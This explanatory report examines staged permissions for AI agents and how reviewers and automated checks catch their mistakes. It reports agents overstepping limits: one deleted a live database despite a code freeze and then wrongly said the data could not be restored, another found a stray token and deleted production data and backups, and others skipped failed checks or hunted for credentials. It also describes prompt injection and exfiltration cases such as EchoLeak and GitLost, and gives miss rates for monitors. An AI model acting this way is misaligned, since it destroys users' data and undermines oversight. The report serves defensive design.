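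The best reply to these doubts is that a record of suggestions is decent evidence about the same kind of task, in the same software, under similar conditions, but weak evidence about anything else. Deciding what evidence to demand before promoting an agent includes deciding how close the match has to be.

### Some mistakes are impossible to undo

A company that delays giving an agent the right to act can still grant it next month, but it can't recover its records if the agent deletes the only copy. This is a reason to wait even when the agent is probably good enough.

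TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes such a loss, which a developer reported on Reddit. The developer had told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. While clearing out an old test folder, the agent found 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the live files. It followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored history that could have restored them, and there was no backup elsewhere. Review might not have helped, because a proposal to empty a test folder looks harmless, but a copy on another machine would have let the developer recover the files.

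Waiting also costs money. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent with payment rights would save a company 1,000 euros a day. A suggestion period of 40 working days then costs 40,000 euros in lost savings. If the wait lowers the chance of a million-euro loss by five percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of 50,000 euros and is worthwhile. The wait is not worthwhile if the worst outcome is a few double payments that suppliers will refund. A small company that a million-euro loss would bankrupt may sensibly wait even if the expected loss prevented is less than 40,000 euros, because bankruptcy would also end its later savings.

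A more theoretical objection is that waiting can never make an agent safe. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove in *SoK* that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always stay within fixed permissions. They imagine an agent that runs an arbitrary program and deletes everything if the program finishes. A perfect safety checker would have to determine whether the program finishes, and computer scientists have long known that no general method can do this.

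The proof rules out certainty about all agents and all inputs. But a company deciding about one invoice agent needs an estimate of its error rate and a limit on what each error can cost, and the proof prevents neither. The proof is still a good reason not to treat promotion as final. Shi and colleagues themselves suggest weighing trust against risk for every action. The software divides a score for the agent's current trustworthiness by a score for how destructive the action could be. It allows the action if the ratio is high, refers it to a person if the ratio is middling, and blocks it if the ratio is low. The scores are hard to set, but under this scheme a good record on small payments doesn't automatically allow an agent to make large ones.

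### Would staging have prevented the accidents?

The best-known accident happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he restored it himself.

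Staging would have prevented this deletion if it had kept the agent away from the live database, but Lemkin could not easily have arranged that. SaaStr complained afterwards that Replit had no planning-only mode, so all work with the agent took place where it could destroy things. Replit's chief executive promised to add one, along with better recovery and automatic separation of the development and live databases. The separation is probably the more important change, because an agent has to write and run code to build software. An agent that could only make suggestions would not have given Lemkin his application, but one confined to a development database could have built it without touching the live records.

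A well-documented case from April 2026 is less favourable to staging. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent had a problem with its credentials during routine work in a test environment. It searched for another access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings.

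Railway later recovered the data. Crane claims that every Railway token could delete everything. Abdelwahab, who gives the provider's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. They agree that this token was far too powerful. Railway has since made all deletions take 48 hours to become final, which lowers *L* for every customer, whether or not they use agents.

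Nobody at PocketOS had promoted the agent to manage live data, so a rule about when to promote it would have made no difference. A period when the agent could only make suggestions would have protected the company only if the agent had been unable to run any commands. The token would still have been on the disk once the agent was allowed to run commands for test work. A token with narrower permissions and a delay before deletion would still have protected the company after the agent was promoted.

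The agent's explanation afterwards, which listed the rules it had broken, received a lot of attention. It is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model will produce a plausible apology whenever it is asked for one.

Anthropic, which makes the model in that case, keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions three entries: an agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to the model being overeager and taking initiative in a way the user had not intended.

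| Situation | What the agent did | What a suggestion-only limit would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Issued a command to delete branches on the shared server | The user could have seen the list and objected |
| A user asked it to "cancel my job" | Picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | The user could have spotted a wrong match |
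| A script needed debugging | Prepared a command to post the script on an outside website | A person would have decided whether to share it |
| A check failed before a software release | Tried again with an option that skips the check | A person would have decided whether to skip it |
| A login failed partway through a task | Searched settings and files for other credentials | Little, because searching is reading |

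In most of these examples, a person would have had a fair chance of stopping the agent, because the problem is visible in the proposal. Anthropic selected the examples and doesn't give the total number of actions they were drawn from, so they can't be used to estimate *p*.

In the failed login, the failed check and the accident at PocketOS, an agent met an obstacle while carrying out a task and went beyond its instructions to get around it. An agent that only suggests seldom meets such obstacles. The invoice agent could recommend payments correctly for six months without anyone learning what it does when the bank rejects its password. The company would have to find that out separately, for instance by making the login fail on purpose in a test system with no real money or usable credentials.

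## Is an agent that can only read harmless?

An agent that can only read can still do harm. It can't pay a bill or delete a file, but it can expose private data, pick up an attacker's instructions from a document, and find passwords that open other systems. Compiling adds another danger, because records that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. The damage depends largely on which data the agent can reach, who wrote the text it reads, and where its output goes.

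### What can go wrong when an agent reads

When the invoice agent opens a supplier record, the software around the model adds the record's contents to the model's input. If another company hosts the model, that company receives the data. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that even software running on a firm's own computers may send retrieved documents and tool results to the model's provider. The agent's activity log may hold another copy. All this can happen without an attack or a mistake, and the contract with the provider may well allow it, but the office should know about it before letting the agent open payroll files.

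OpenAI also points out that disclosure can't always be undone. An office can correct a wrong ledger entry, but it can't make someone forget an employee's medical bill. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When an agent opens files it shouldn't see, their owner has to find out what it read and where copies went, and decide whether to notify anyone, even if no records were changed.

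Reading also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text planted in a document for instructions. The model receives its owner's instructions and the text of an invoice as one stream, and it can't reliably tell which has authority. Almost anyone can plant text for the invoice agent to read, because almost anyone can send a company an invoice. Even if the agent can only make suggestions, the planted text might lead it to recommend paying a false invoice or to leave a mismatch out of its table. A clerk who accepts the recommendation then makes the payment with a valid login.

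Files and logs also often contain passwords and access tokens, like the one behind the PocketOS deletion. Microsoft (2026) found a related weakness in a version of Claude Code that runs inside the automation service of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The software could remove secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, but the developers had not given the same protection to the file-reading tool, which looked less dangerous. That tool could reach the key that the workflow used for Anthropic's models. After Microsoft reported the problem, Anthropic released version 2.1.128, which blocked access to the sensitive system files.

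An agent can use a password only if it has some way to log in. Suppose the invoice agent can make web requests and finds the bank login in an old email. It now has the access it needs to make payments, although the company still believes the agent is at the reading stage.

### What compiling adds

Suppose the agent may see each department's monthly pay total but no individual salaries. In March, the total for a department of 12 is 61,400 euros. One person leaves, nothing else changes, and in April the total is 56,900 euros. Anyone who compares the totals can work out that the person who left earned 4,500 euros a month, so access to the totals also gives the agent a salary it has no permission to see.

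Invoices can reveal confidential plans in the same way. A law firm might bill a company for work on a project with a code name, a travel agent for two directors' flights to Gothenburg, and a software company for secure document storage under the same code name. Each invoice is routine, but someone who reads a table that groups them by project could infer that the company plans to buy a competitor in Gothenburg.

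People could always have worked this out, but few had time to open thousands of invoices. An agent can do it in an afternoon, perhaps in response to an innocent request to group last quarter's costs by project. Ordinary permissions don't prevent it because they apply to each record separately. Labeling the new table as strictly as its most confidential source doesn't help either if every source had a mild label. The table may also end up in a folder that forty people can open, though only three of them could open the law firm's invoices. Someone has to look at the finished table before deciding who may see it.

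### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most of these dangers become much worse if the data can reach an outsider. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into fetching private data and sending it to them. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this attack.

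He has little faith in products that claim to detect planted instructions. Vendors may advertise that a filter catches 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If an attacker sends 50 differently worded messages and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each, it has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of catching them all. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that recognises one wording may recognise similar ones, but the attacker can also learn from each failure. The invoice agent's ordinary mistakes, by contrast, don't come from someone searching for a way past the clerk.

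Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three at once, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and must have supervision from a person or some other reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because planted text can lead an agent to delete records as well as leak them. The invoice office could satisfy the rule in three ways.

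| What the agent goes without | How the office could arrange it | What the office gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | The agent reads only orders and records written by the company's own staff | The agent can't read the invoices |
| Private data | The agent reads invoices on an isolated system | The agent can't compare them with orders |
| Changes and external communication | The agent reads everything but shows its results only to a clerk | The clerk has to make the payments and send the replies |

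Only the last arrangement lets one agent do the job, and it is the same as the read, compile and suggest stages. The Rule of Two and the ordering principle therefore give the same result for this office, but not for some other agents. One of Meta's hypothetical examples is a research assistant that fills in forms on any website but has no access to private data beyond the user's request. Another is a programming agent that changes live internal systems but reads only material from trusted authors. Both would satisfy the Rule of Two on their first day, but under the strong form of the ordering they would need a performance record before they could act.

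Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. The rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and a human supervisor may approve a warning without thinking. Meta also leaves out what it regards as less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. But in an invoice office, for example, a false recommendation to pay could be the most expensive thing an attacker achieves.

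### Comments, links and suggestions as ways out

An agent that can't send email may still be able to send data out. Willison notes that data can leave through any web request, including one that loads an image, and through a link that the user clicks. A web address can contain information, and whoever runs the server sees the address. A read-only permission limits what an agent can alter, but the agent can still reveal information by fetching a web page.

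Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email, had this problem in 2025. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. Copilot could draw on a stranger's email and the user's internal files in the same answer, and the answer could include an image that the user's browser loaded without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

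According to Willison, vendors usually fix such flaws promptly by blocking the route through which data leaks. The model remains just as likely to follow planted text, so data can leak again if someone connects a tool that opens another route.

In GitLost, a flaw that the security company Noma published in July 2026, the exit was a comment. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets developers describe a chore in plain English and have an agent carry it out. Levi, in *GitLost*, the discoverer's own account, lists the settings that combined in the vulnerable workflow:

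- The workflow started when someone or something assigned an issue, which is a report or request that outsiders can submit to a public project.
- The agent read the issue's title and text.
- The agent could read the organisation's other repositories, or code stores, including private ones.
- The agent could post a comment in reply.

Each setting is reasonable for an agent that answers questions about code. Together, they let the agent copy the contents of a file from a private repository into a public comment, despite GitHub's guardrails. Levi demonstrated this on Noma's own test repositories.

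EchoLeak was repaired, but The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitLost had no fix in code. Noma had proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it. In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had already warned that a manipulated agent could hide secrets in issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub's first mitigation was to isolate the agent behind a firewall, but a firewall alone won't stop leaks through comments, because the workflow is supposed to produce comments.

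GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that agents now run read-only by default and separate jobs make the changes. These protections don't cover workflows that a team has given direct write permission or custom jobs. A read-only default alone would not have prevented GitLost, where the harm came from broad read access and a comment that the team had allowed.

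An agent that can only suggest can still leak data if a person sends what it drafts. Suppose a supplier emails to ask why a payment is late, and text planted in the email leads the invoice agent to draft a reply that mentions a competitor's prices. The clerk checks that the explanation for the delay is correct and sends the reply. OpenAI discusses a similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Requiring approval before a response goes out limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read the sensitive data and could leak it through any other route it is permitted to use. Approval also helps prevent leaks only if the clerk checks whether the supplier should see everything in the draft, as well as whether the draft is accurate.

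### Comparing the risk of a read and a write

If some reads are more dangerous than some writes, an organisation needs a way to compare them. The scheme in which Shi and colleagues weigh trust against risk includes a formula for the risk of each action:

*risk* = max(*confidentiality*, *irreversibility*, *scope*)

Confidentiality measures how sensitive the data is. Irreversibility measures how much the action changes and how costly it would be to restore the earlier state, and scope measures how far the effects could spread. The formula ignores how likely the harm is. With invented scores between 0 and 1, it gives these results for the invoice agent:

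| Tool call | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Scope | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public price list | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mark an invoice "under review" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Read a supplier's bank details | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Pay an invoice | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Reading the bank details is much riskier than marking the invoice, and almost as risky as paying it. An average would hide this, because two mild scores would pull the serious one down to 0.3, whereas the maximum keeps the serious score. On these figures, an office that grants every read right before any write right grants at least one riskier right before a safer one.

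The scores are a matter of judgement, and Shi and colleagues assigned those in their case studies instead of measuring them. The formula gives reads a very low irreversibility score because they change no records, so the permanence of a leak has to count under confidentiality. More seriously, the formula rates one action at a time. Reading each of the two payroll totals might score 0.2, and the maximum across both reads is still 0.2, even though the totals together reveal a salary.

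The scheme accounts for part of the lethal trifecta by lowering the agent's trust score when it takes in text from a doubtful source. One case study gives unverified web content a source score of 0.1. Suppose the invoice agent has a trust score of 0.9 while it works from the company's own records. Dividing 0.9 by the risk of reading bank details gives about 1.3, just above the safe threshold of 1.2 from another case study. If the agent then reads a stranger's text and its trust score drops to 0.09, the ratio falls to 0.13 and the software blocks the same read.

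Following these scores literally would keep the agent very safe but stop it from doing any work, because every invoice is a text from outside the company. After opening one, the agent couldn't even mark it "under review", since 0.09 divided by 0.2 is only 0.45.

### Making reading safer

The simplest control is least privilege, which here means letting the agent read only what its task requires. The invoice agent needs only the order and the supplier record for the invoice it is handling. If it can open only those, text planted in the invoice can expose little that the supplier doesn't already know. OpenAI recommends using short-lived credentials limited to a particular task and resource, and keeping them out of the text the model sees. In GitLost, the agent could not have read the private file if its credential had covered only the public repository. These limits need to be rechecked after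 software updates, because an update may allow a read-only connection to write or to send data somewhere new.

An office can also separate untrusted text from private data. One session reads the invoice and fills in fixed fields, such as the order number, the quantity and the amount. An ordinary program checks that each field contains a number of the right length, and a new session compares those numbers with the company's records without seeing the invoice's text. An attacker can still enter a false amount, but the comparison with the order is meant to catch that. A free-text field would weaken the separation because it could carry an attacker's instructions into the second session. The separation also loses information. If a note explains that 12 replacement units were added to an order of 40, the second session won't receive it when checking why the supplier billed for 52.

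Meta describes a variation for agents that need the web. A session can start with internet access and no private data, then switch to internal systems once the software has disabled the agent's outside communication. The switch has to be permanent, because an agent that returned to the web could take the private data with it.

If planted text reaches an agent with private data, limits on outgoing traffic are the remaining protection. The office can allow connections only to a short list of destinations and stop the agent's answers from loading images. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant may open web addresses that trusted sources return, but not addresses it constructed itself. Comments and drafts need limits too. For example, the office can show an agent's replies only to staff until someone has checked them for private data.

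OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination, because a tool that reads sensitive data and a tool that sends messages can each look acceptable when reviewed separately. The invoice office could run such a test with a fictitious supplier record and a sample invoice containing a harmless planted instruction. If details from the fictitious record appear in a reply to the sender or in an outgoing web request, the office has found a way data can leak without losing any real data.

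## Do people catch the mistakes in what an agent suggests?

People often miss an agent's mistakes, especially plausible ones that come after a long run of good suggestions. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, only about one tester in seven stopped a plainly dangerous command. The setting was artificial, and the figure may not hold in an invoice office, but it is low enough that organisations should measure how well their reviewers catch mistakes before relying on them. Automated checks did much better than the testers in the same experiment, but much worse in some independent tests.

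### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. If the invoice agent recommends paying a bill that has already been paid, and the clerk agrees even though the earlier payment is on the screen, the clerk has made an error of commission. If the agent's table leaves out a mismatch and the clerk never looks for one, that is an error of omission. Checking takes effort, and people see little reason to check a machine that has been right a hundred times, so a more reliable agent can have a less attentive reviewer.

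In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see how people perform as machines take over more of a task. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the machine did, using the four stages of work from the 2000 model and the levels within each stage. They then compared that ranking with people's performance using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

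More automation was correlated with better performance while the machine was working (0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). With more automation, people also tended to understand less of what was going on (−0.29). The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also helped to choose an action, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

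For an AI agent, that boundary lies between compiling and suggesting, one step before the most important one in this ordering, between suggesting and acting. Letting an agent act means a mistake can take effect without a person, while letting it suggest may make the person less likely to notice the mistake. A clerk has to work out what each mismatch means when the agent supplies only a table of them, but may not open the table when the agent also suggests "pay". An office worried about this could stop the agent at compiling for its largest invoices, or have the clerk record a decision before seeing the agent's. Either choice gives up much of the time that suggestions save.

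The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. A wrong recommendation also looks just like a correct one, so it is harder to notice than a breakdown.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that students were the only participants in 14 of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments. In the one with air traffic controllers, more automation had no measurable effect. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full simulator, and more automation improved their understanding of the situation without changing their routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may be a useful guide to simple work. Comparing an invoice with an order is probably closer to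 a task that students learn in a few hours than to running a reactor, so their criticism gives the invoice office little reason to dismiss the meta-analysis.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In auto mode, a separate AI model, instead of the user, decides whether the coding agent may carry out an action. To compare the model's decisions with people's, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

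The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can work out how many commands both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
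|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. The check missed 116 commands. If the testers had caught these at their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16, but they stopped 6, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too. Adding a reviewer helps less than the reviewer's overall catch rate suggests if the reviewer and the check miss the same mistakes.

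The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer guarding a live database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful, and the planted command was meant to be obvious. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused, although an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%. It also doesn't say whether the planted command appeared at a random point, so the decline over a session could partly reflect differences between people who worked through many prompts and people who saw few.

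The result also doesn't transfer directly from programming commands to invoices. As an illustration, though, suppose the invoice clerk catches 13.6% of mistakes instead of 60%. With the earlier figures of a 2% error rate, a 500-euro loss per error and a 2-euro review, the average cost per invoice is 10.64 euros with review and 10 euros without it. At the 5% catch rate seen late in a session, the cost with review rises to 11.50 euros. However, a clerk who only glances at the screen and clicks may take a few seconds, and a review that costs less than 1.36 euros saves money even at the 13.6% catch rate.

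At a catch rate of 13.6%, the clerk would also notice only about 11 of the agent's 80 monthly mistakes, so the agent's recorded error rate would be 0.3% instead of 2%.

### What refusal rates can and cannot show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 3% of individual approval prompts but 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Anthropic interprets the 3% figure as a sign that people click through prompts by reflex.

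That may be true, but a refusal rate doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10, a rate of 1%. A reviewer who refused 30 commands at random would have a rate of 3% but would probably stop none of the dangerous ones. The 39% is just as ambiguous, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

It is also a mistake to treat approval as trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A company that let the invoice agent pay a supplier automatically because the clerk had approved its last 50 invoices could be granting permanent permission based on approvals the clerk gave out of fatigue.

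Even so, the gap between 3% and 39% is a reason to consider what people are asked to review. A plan arrives before the work starts and covers many steps in ordinary language. It also shows how the agent understands the task, which users seem to watch for. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command.

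People reviewing a plan can't catch a danger that arises after they approve it. The PocketOS agent looked for another access token only after its own credentials failed, so a plan approved beforehand would not have mentioned deleting a storage volume. Reviewing plans is a good way to catch a wrong goal, but individual actions still need limits.

### What independent studies have found

No independent study has repeated Anthropic's experiment, but several have produced results consistent with it. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who reviewed the code carefully therefore did not reliably check the agent's actions with the same care,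 even though a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers working on safety-critical systems were also more likely than others to approve without close review for six of the seven types of action. The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and it can't show how many harmful actions they let through.

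People may miss an agent's mistakes even when they read its work carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the problem, and others misread the evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants shown a detailed display of the agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

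People can miss an agent's mistakes because they aren't paying attention or because they lack the information to spot them, and these problems need different remedies. A clerk who has stopped reading the agent's suggestions needs fewer decisions to make or a reason to stay alert. But if the clerk carefully reads a suggestion to pay a supplier and can't see that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, the clerk needs better information.

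### Helping the reviewer

One remedy for inattention is to ask for approval less often. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system that keeps people involved in an agent's work, has a language model decide which actions need approval. The model is told to ask a person if an action is irreversible, could be harmful or could have a significant impact, or if it is unsure. Typing potentially sensitive information needs approval, but clicking a button that only changes what is in focus on the screen doesn't. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that each prompt would get more attention if there were fewer of them, but the experiment didn't test that directly.

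Combining decisions works only if a person can still judge the result. A button that approves 150 invoices at once would save the clerk many clicks, but it would also remove any real review of each invoice. It would be better for the clerk to approve a rule, such as paying every invoice that is under 500 euros, exactly matches its order and lists a bank account the company has paid before. An ordinary program can enforce that rule, which leaves the clerk time to review the exceptions.

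When people are unable to judge a suggestion, one remedy is to show the evidence beside it, but many prompts show very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that show "Allow this action?" with no context, and others that display a raw command which only technical users can judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them, and that the prompt was uninformative in 31 cases. Even a short command can hide its effects, since approving a setup script means approving whatever it contains. In an invoice office, the equivalent is a prompt that reads "Pay invoice 4471?" without showing the order, earlier payments or recent changes to the supplier's account.

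The clearest evidence that this information matters comes from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested software approvers on pairs of tasks. The agent received the same request and ran the same command in both tasks, but in one of them the tool behind the command secretly deleted or overwrote a file. An AI model that saw only the conversation and the command could not tell the two tasks apart. It blocked a command in 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

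The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gave the model a short report of what had changed. The approver kept the changes or discarded them. False blocks fell to 1.0% and harm to 7.8%. In one case, the report showed that a tool meant to deploy a project had also replaced a source file with a comment. A payment system could similarly show the exact ledger entries a batch would create before anyone releases the money. But the method can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a trial payment to a real bank.

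Evidence for human reviewers is more mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* also tested a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve without scrutiny four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, but this may be because more careful people do both. The two results suggest that a display should show facts that could contradict the agent, such as a changed account number, because a clearer explanation of the agent's reasoning may only make the reviewer more confident. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends also showing whether the action can be undone.

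### Measuring the reviewer

An office can estimate its clerk's catch rate by planting mistakes. Suppose it adds 50 false recommendations to a month's queue, each resembling a real error, and has software remove them before any money moves. If the clerk catches 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, plausibly between about 46% and 72%. If the clerk also caught 48 real mistakes that month, the agent probably made about 80 in total, a figure the ordinary record doesn't show. This estimate depends on the planted mistakes being about as hard to spot as the real ones, because obvious fakes would inflate the catch rate. Planting mistakes may also help the clerk stay alert by making mistakes less rare.

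A second clerk who processes a sample of invoices blind, as in estimating the agent's error rate, also finds mistakes that nobody thought to plant. But a 5% sample of 4,000 invoices contains only 200, and an agent with a 2% error rate will make about four mistakes in them. The first clerk, who catches 60% of mistakes, will miss one or two. That is too few to estimate a catch rate, so the office would do better to measure the clerk with planted errors and concentrate the second review on large or unusual payments.

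Two clerks who each catch 60% of mistakes will together catch 84% only if their misses are unrelated. If both rely on the same incomplete table, the second may catch almost nothing the first missed. Seeing that a colleague has approved a suggestion also gives the second clerk a reason not to check it.

### Automated checking

The remaining option is to have software review each action. Claude Code now does this by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

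Auto mode lets the agent read and edit files inside the project folder unchecked, but sends commands and requests to outside services to the checking model. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first has blocked. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

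In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to overwriting the code's shared history. Telling an invoice agent to "sort out the March invoices" could cause the same confusion, because it's unclear whether the agent may pay them.

The 17% comes from 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Other tests have given very different results.

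| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026, 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Anthropic, March 2026, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | Same 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August 2026, 1,053 planted commands | 11% | No figure |
| Apollo Research, artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% | No figure |
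| Ji and colleagues, April 2026, ambiguous requests | 81% | 31.9% of harmless actions that reached the check |

The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used requests that made the user's aim clear but not how far the agent should go. More than a third of the agents' changes were file edits inside the project, which the check doesn't examine. The check missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to the different kind of work. Their test is deliberately hard, but vague requests are common in offices, and an average over routine actions is a poor guide to how the check handles them. Anthropic has changed the check since April. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples, and Anthropic reports that improvements then cut the miss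 rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested auto mode, but they used other companies' models as both the agent and the checker, so their results reflect the design more than Anthropic's own model. On 682 programming tasks in which a careless approach would cause harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no check. Harm hidden inside a tool is hard to spot, both for a checker that reads only text and for a person who sees only a command. When the researchers hid the harm this way, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%.

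Evidence from real use is more favourable. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

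The comparison doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions under auto mode, a smaller share of its flagged sessions would involve serious harm, even if auto mode prevented none.

A separate checker can be useful even when it is the same model as the agent, because a model can evidently recognise a harmful step and still take it in the middle of a job. *SEAM* (2026) tested models as both reviewer and agent on the same harmful tasks. As a reviewer, GLM-5.3-Flash answered "stop" on 405 tasks, but as the agent it went ahead with 164 of them (40%). For other models and settings, the share ranged from 16% to 68%.

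Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment casts doubt on that advice if "review" means answering one more prompt after fifty others. The advice makes more sense for a clerk who checks a few large payments a day, sees the order and account history for each, and works in an office that has tested how often the clerk catches mistakes.

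## How can software let an agent propose a change without making it?

Software can let an agent propose a change without making it by writing the proposal to a file and giving the credential for the change to a different program. A clerk or automated checker may still miss a bad proposal, but the agent can't skip the check. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system involved in GitLost, works this way. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rely more on modes, which set what the agent may do without asking.

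### An instruction is not a permission

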